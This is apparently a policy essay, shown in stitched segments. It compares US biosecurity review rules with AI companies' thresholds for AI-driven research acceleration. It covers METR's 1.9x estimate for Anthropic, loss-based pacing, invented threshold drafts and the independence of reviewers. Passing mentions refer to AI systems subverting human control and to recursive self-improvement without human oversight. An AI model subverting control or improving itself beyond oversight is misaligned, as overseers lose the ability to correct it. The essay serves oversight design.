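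Even well-informed people had expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Yet about six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz thinks anyone surprised by METR's figure should have taken the companies' own statements more seriously.

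The prospectus is also relevant to who can hold Anthropic to its plan. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request outside reviews, will generally choose a majority of the board. But the seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

### The same evidence under OpenAI's and Google's rules

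In February, Google had placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert level for AI research, and in July OpenAI had judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement. Those findings concern older models than Mythos 5.2, and the companies used different tests, so the findings do not show that Anthropic was moving faster than Google or OpenAI.

METR's estimate would lead to different results under each company's wording. OpenAI's one-fifth test for Critical requires progress at five times the old pace, so an estimate of 1.9 times falls far short. OpenAI's High level requires a model to help each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. If Anthropic's staff really were doing ten times as much work, the models they used would surely pass that test. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate would probably count as "substantially" faster under Google's "acceleration" level,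 without any need for a forecast.

The threshold that Google gave as an example in 2024 and later abandoned, a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress, would have been the closest call. Under the growth figures in Anthropic's example, an overall rate of 1.9 requires algorithms to improve 2.8 times as fast, just short of triple.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to pace development without measuring acceleration. He published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

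Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and welcomes shared measures for pacing. Loss is attractive after the dispute over 1.9 because a company can measure it before it finishes training a model, and does not have to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI or how much of its progress was due to AI.

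But Kaplan also warns that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. So a company could stop at an agreed loss limit and keep making its models better at AI research.

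## What the biosecurity record implies for writing AI thresholds

METR and Anthropic saw much the same evidence in 2026 but described it differently, largely because Anthropic's policy did not specify how sure anyone had to be that progress had doubled. US officials had argued over similar wording in biosecurity policy since 2006. The biosecurity and AI records can be compared on each of the five parts of a review rule.

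| Part | US biosecurity rules | AI companies' research thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 15 agents in 2012, any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing in 2026 | Anthropic names four fields and tests one; OpenAI and Google cover only AI research |
| Effect | Kinds of change, such as greater transmissibility, mostly with no minimum size | Sizes of change, such as a twofold or fivefold rate of progress |
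| Baseline | Usually unstated | Stated, but partly hypothetical at Anthropic |
| Evidence | "Reasonably anticipated", undefined until 2024 | "Observe or expect" at Anthropic, still undefined |
| Who decides | Scientists, their institutions and the agencies that fund them | The company's own leaders |

The AI companies have defined the size of the effect and the baseline better than the biosecurity rules did. Reviewers applying the 2012 policy could not tell how much more transmissible a virus had to become, or compared with which virus. Anthropic and OpenAI give a multiple and a starting point. But a multiple is less useful when it is hard to measure, and METR's range for Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The companies have largely repeated the biosecurity rules' weaknesses on foresight and on who decides. These judgements are inferences from the texts, since the two sets of rules have never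 governed the same cases.

### Earlier attempts at the comparison

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI misuse, asked which norms from other dual-use fields apply to AI and at what level to apply them. It recommended studying failed controls as well as successful ones.

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) rewrote NSABB's seven categories of worrying result for language models. The category for changing which hosts a pathogen can infect became one for making harm easy enough for more kinds of people to attempt. The category for making a population more susceptible to disease became one for making society dependent on text written by AI. They concluded that research on large language models as a whole can count as dual-use research of concern, though they did not want to prohibit it.

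NSABB wrote its categories to identify a small part of a large, mostly harmless field, but the rewritten categories cover the entire field. A reviewer assessing ten models would learn only that all ten qualify. Grinbaum and Adomaitis value the label partly as a political signal that the technology matters, but a threshold has to separate some models from others.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, took a narrower approach. They propose controls on new data that could teach AI models to design dangerous viruses, and would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. From decades of US research oversight, they draw four principles:

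- rules should leave little room for local, subjective decisions;
- a neutral body should enforce them;
- scientists should get a decision by a guaranteed date and be able to appeal;
- the rules should bind all scientists, whoever funds them.

Evans, Beal and colleagues (2020), in *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance*, were less confident that anyone knows which rules work. They wrote that there was no system for learning from biosecurity policies, and urged officials to treat each policy as a hypothesis and decide at the start how to measure its success.

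These works mainly concern misuse or laboratory biology. Extending them to the pace of research requires a further inference, and not all of their advice still applies.

### One threshold in three drafts

Suppose a company wants to review any model that could make a dangerous field advance too fast for safeguards to keep up, and its staff write three drafts of the rule. The drafts, the models and the verdicts on those models are all invented.

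- **A list:** a model needs special review if it can review literature, design experiments, write research code or analyse results in AI, energy, robotics or weapons development.
- **A measured effect:** a model needs special review if six months of measurements show the company's AI capabilities rising at least twice as fast as in 2024.
- **An expert judgement:** a model needs special review if a panel of experts reasonably expects it to speed up research dramatically in any field where fast progress could threaten international security.

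The company has four models. A literature-search tool saves each scientist three hours in a 40-hour week, so they get about 8% more done. A protein-design model cuts the time to design a new protein, whether a medicine or a toxin, from a year to a month. A coding agent lets one laboratory's engineers write code four times as fast, but the laboratory progresses only about a third faster overall because its experiments take as long as before. An internal model doubles the pace of AI progress. The company wants to review only the protein-design model and the internal model.

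| Model | Should it go to review? | List | Measured effect | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature-search tool | No | Wrongly caught | Left alone | Left alone |
| Protein-design model | Yes | Missed | Missed | Probably caught |
| Coding agent | No | Wrongly caught | Left alone | Uncertain |
| Internal model | Yes | Caught | Caught six months late | Caught, if the panel knows about it |

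The list covers the literature-search tool because AI researchers read papers too. It leaves out the protein-design model because the company sells it for drug development, which is not one of the four fields. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) objects more generally that the same techniques can design medicines and harmful substances, so rules should depend on risk and not solely on the name of a field. The company could narrow the list to models that can do all four tasks. That would exempt the literature-search tool, but it could also exempt a model that doubles the pace of progress while people still analyse the results.

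Measuring the effect produces no false alarms here, but it cannot detect acceleration outside AI. To extend the measurement to other fields, the company would need data on progress in its customers' laboratories, and nobody keeps an index of progress in toxin design. Measurement is also slow, because after six months at twice the old pace, the company has already made what used to be a year's worth of progress.

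The panel does best in theory because its members can consider the purpose of the rule, but their answer on the coding agent is hard to predict. Some would be impressed by the fourfold increase in code, and others would focus on the laboratory's overall progress. NSABB's members split 12 to 6 over one of the bird flu papers after reading the same manuscript.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree about a model. The list would probably meet that standard most easily, yet evaluators using it would agree on the wrong answer for three of the four models. Agreement makes a rule predictable and fair to the people it covers, but it doesn't show that the rule catches the right cases.

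Four chosen cases cannot show how often each draft would fail in practice. The coding agent is also a debatable case, because a company that wanted early warning might want to review it.

### Pairing a list with a judgement of effect

The 2012 biosecurity policy combined a list with a judgement, and covered only projects that met both. Horsepox was not on the list, so nobody would have had to consider what the work might enable. An AI threshold would be safer if it required only one of the two. Every listed model would then get an initial review, and so would any unlisted model that someone expected to accelerate research in general.

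Evans and colleagues describe a small-scale version of this problem. The International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition draws about 6,000 students and community-laboratory members a year from more than 40 countries. Its organisers used to compare teams' genetic sequences with those of known pathogens. They found that the comparisons flagged harmless work and missed some projects with security implications, so they began screening for what a sequence does. The article gives no error rates for either method, so it does not show how much the change helped.

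Bloomfield and colleagues combine the two approaches. They define each level of control by what data could teach a model, and give examples of data types that might qualify. They would have an expert board turn these into firm rules, for instance by naming virus families and amounts of data. They acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, which could make their examples wrong.

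Considering unlisted cases takes work, which is one reason US officials kept their list to 15 agents. The workload is a weaker objection for AI companies. US biosecurity rules cover hundreds of institutions, many with several relevant laboratories, whereas an AI company trains only a few major models a year and could consider each one.

Deciding what to put on the list is harder. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends training compute as a first filter because companies can measure it easily and forecast it early, even though it is a poor guide to risk. Training compute is a particularly poor guide to acceleration, since a laboratory can speed up its research by running more copies of a model it has already trained.

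A list of uses might work better, because staff can check how they are using a model more easily than they can estimate how much it speeds them up. Anthropic's policy already has one such item, which requires a Risk Report to cover any internal model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

### Defining the standard of foresight

Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US policies for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", which they consider vague, but they use the same phrase to define every restricted level in their own scheme. They expect technical rules to replace it later. The phrase is hard to avoid because any rule that applies before harm occurs has to describe an uncertain future.

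An AI company could at least attach a probability and a time frame to "expect". Suppose its forecasters see a 30% chance that AI progress will double within six months and a 60% chance that it will double within a year. If "expect" means more likely than not within six months, the company has not met its threshold. It has met the threshold if the policy instead uses a one-year time frame or requires only a 25% chance.

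Many people in biology would welcome clearer rules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites interviews with 130 people from universities, government, industry and policy, 74% of whom wanted clearer governance standards. This is evidence of frustration with the current rules, but not that numerical thresholds would work better than thresholds described in words.

A numerical threshold also gives a company that wants to proceed a reason to report a lower probability, such as 24% when the rule applies at 25%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists this incentive among its arguments against risk thresholds. Publishing the forecasts would help, because outsiders could later check whether events given a 25% chance happened about a quarter of the time. But with only a few forecasts a year, that check would take many years.

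Even so, a rough probability with a date is better than "expect" alone. Anthropic's November filing used only "expect", so readers had no forecast to test.

### Fixing the baseline, and leaving it fixed

Reviewers of Boston University's hybrid coronavirus had to choose a baseline after seeing the results, and the choice determined whether the virus looked more dangerous. Anthropic sets its baselines in advance in its policy but can change them. It revised its research threshold in April and July 2026, and told investors in November that it might rewrite the policy again, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing.

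Mowshowitz now takes such policies "seriously" but not "literally". If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or otherwise ignore the result. If a model is clearly dangerous but falls outside the wording, he expects the company to act as though it had crossed. This discretion may produce sensible decisions, but it removes most of the value of committing in advance, because outsiders have to trust the company's judgement when the company is under the most pressure.

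Mowshowitz opposes rules that can only become stricter, since companies would then avoid writing strict ones. The bar for changing a rule should be highest when the change affects a model already awaiting a decision. A policy could apply this by having amended wording cover only models whose training begins after the amendment. A company would then sometimes have to follow a rule it had come to think was wrong, and might pay for needless precautions.

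A fixed baseline can also become misleading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a laboratory may need more automation just to maintain its current pace. Comparing the laboratory with its own past would then hide how much it depends on AI, and nobody can observe the same laboratory without AI.

Anthropic's threshold requires progress to double on both comparisons, so the result can depend on the one that outsiders cannot check. Drafters could base the result on the historical comparison and have the company publish its estimate of the other. This would make the threshold easier to reach and check. The company would still need to show that AI plausibly explained the increase, because otherwise a surge in chip purchases could trigger the rule.

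### Publishing decided cases

Evans and colleagues recommend sharing case studies promptly, including failures and near misses. In 2016 a student team at iGEM said it was developing a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population. The organisers worked with the team and outside experts to find out what the students had actually made, then produced one of the first policies on gene drives and published what they had learned. By contrast, HHS approved two bird flu projects under its 2017 framework without publishing its reasoning, so other scientists could not learn from the decisions.

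AI companies could publish short accounts of borderline decisions, explaining which evidence mattered and what would have changed the result. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly do this, but the company redacts much of its evidence on acceleration because publishing it could help competitors. Evans and colleagues similarly acknowledge that, in biology, describing a danger the rules don't cover could help someone exploit it, but they think describing how the review works is less risky.

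Old decisions also lose relevance quickly in AI. A decision about whether a model could replace a junior researcher is little help in assessing a model that runs hundreds of experiments unattended.

Hypothetical cases would avoid both problems. Gryphon's consultants used them in 2016 to find weak points in NSABB's draft definition. A company could have several reviewers separately assess the same 20 hypothetical models, then publish how often they agreed. If they often disagreed, the company could fix the threshold's wording before it had to decide about a real model. This would be a cheap version of the experiments that Evans and colleagues want, though reviewers may feel less pressure when judging hypothetical models than when judging one their employer wants to release.

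### An earlier and milder trigger

Anthropic concedes in its policy that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding precautions "may be sensible". Until February 2026, the policy had one for automating an entry-level researcher's work. In its May review, METR (2026) noted that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate the work, which is a good reason to have an early threshold.

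A milder response would also weaken the incentive, described by Williams and Freund, to avoid declaring a threshold crossed. If the first trigger required only monthly measurements and access for an outside reviewer, the company would have less to lose by declaring early that it had been met.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes several measures that such a trigger could use. They include the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than labour; how researchers divide their time; the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert human control; and whether safety research and oversight keep up with capabilities. A company could collect most of this data without estimating how it would have progressed without AI.

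The main weakness of these measures is that they can rise while progress stays the same. An early trigger based on them would therefore cause false alarms, perhaps many, and staff might stop taking it seriously.

The biosecurity record also suggests a danger in stopping work before deciding whether a rule applies, which is why the 2014 funding pause and the NIH's 2025 suspensions were damaging. A false alarm that leads to extra measurements does far less damage, as long as nobody later turns the early trigger into a ban without narrowing its definition.

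### Separating the reviewer from the company

Bloomfield and colleagues worry that neither the NIH, as a funder, nor the institutions it funds are objective enough to oversee research. They want Congress to create an independent board that isn't hostile to scientists or made up of their funders. Scientists would still make the first classification, ideally using a simple tool provided by the board.

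Evans and colleagues similarly question the assumption that scientists are best placed to govern themselves, since many have no training in security. They add that scientists may know best how to reduce a risk once someone has identified it. For AI, this suggests letting the company collect the evidence and propose safeguards, while someone else decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has adopted part of this. Its policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. But the reviewer only comments, and the company still decides. Anthropic says in the policy that third parties would probably be the best judges of developers' safety arguments across the industry.

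An outside judge would still depend on the company's evidence. Most of the informative data on automated AI research belongs to the laboratories, and even METR could not publish much of what it saw. A judge who could see the evidence but not publish it might reach better decisions, but the public would have to trust the judge instead of the company.

An independent reviewer can also delay harmless research by working slowly. Bloomfield and colleagues sensibly propose guaranteed deadlines and appeals for scientists, but a rule also has to specify what happens if the reviewer misses a deadline. If the company may then proceed, it has a reason to supply evidence late, but if it must wait, the reviewer can block a model by doing nothing. Starting the review period only when the reviewer has received a defined set of data would reduce the company's incentive to delay.

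*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives another reason to involve governments. Someone has to weigh possible deaths against the benefits of faster medicine and decide how much uncertainty is tolerable. These are choices about what a society will accept, and the paper argues that regulators are the most legitimate people to make them. It also acknowledges that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so regulators who set a precise limit today might have no good way to tell whether a company had exceeded it.

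### Where the comparison fails

Biologists usually propose one experiment at a time, so a reviewer can read the proposal and ask for changes or refuse permission before the work starts. AI research has some similar points for review, such as the start of a large training run or the release of a model. But research can also speed up between these points, without anyone submitting a proposal, as staff learn to use a model better, connect it to more tools and run more copies of it.

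For this reason, a research-acceleration threshold needs regular reviews as well as reviews of particular models. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and that interval should probably shorten as the pace of research increases. Biosecurity offers some precedent. University committees had to re-review risky projects every year, but they assessed individual projects rather than how fast the whole university worked.

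The method of enforcement transfers even less well to AI. US biosecurity policy has mostly relied on threatening to withdraw grants. Grinbaum and Adomaitis pointed out in 2023 that this does not work on AI developers, which rely mainly on private money. Governments would need another means of enforcement, such as a licence like Canada's or a law like California's that holds companies to their published frameworks.

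Grinbaum and Adomaitis also worried that cheap, widely available models would be too dispersed to control. Their concern is fair for misuse, but less so for dramatic acceleration at the frontier. The strongest evidence of such acceleration so far comes from a company with enormous computing power, and a government could identify such companies far more easily than it could find every laboratory able to alter a virus.

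Measurement also seems easier in AI, because evaluators can test a finished model, whereas biosecurity reviewers must judge an experiment before it happens. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, a biological model, left certain viral data out of its training, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect people. When researchers later trained it on some of the missing data, it improved. They could observe the effect of adding the data without making a virus.

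Measuring acceleration is harder because the effect appears across a whole company, and no developer is likely to withhold AI from half its researchers as a test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that model abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure as they improved.

The advantage disappears for a model that does not exist yet. A company deciding whether to let its current AI systems build their successor cannot test the successor first. It has to predict what the work will produce and how bad a mistake would be, much as a virologist does before altering a virus.
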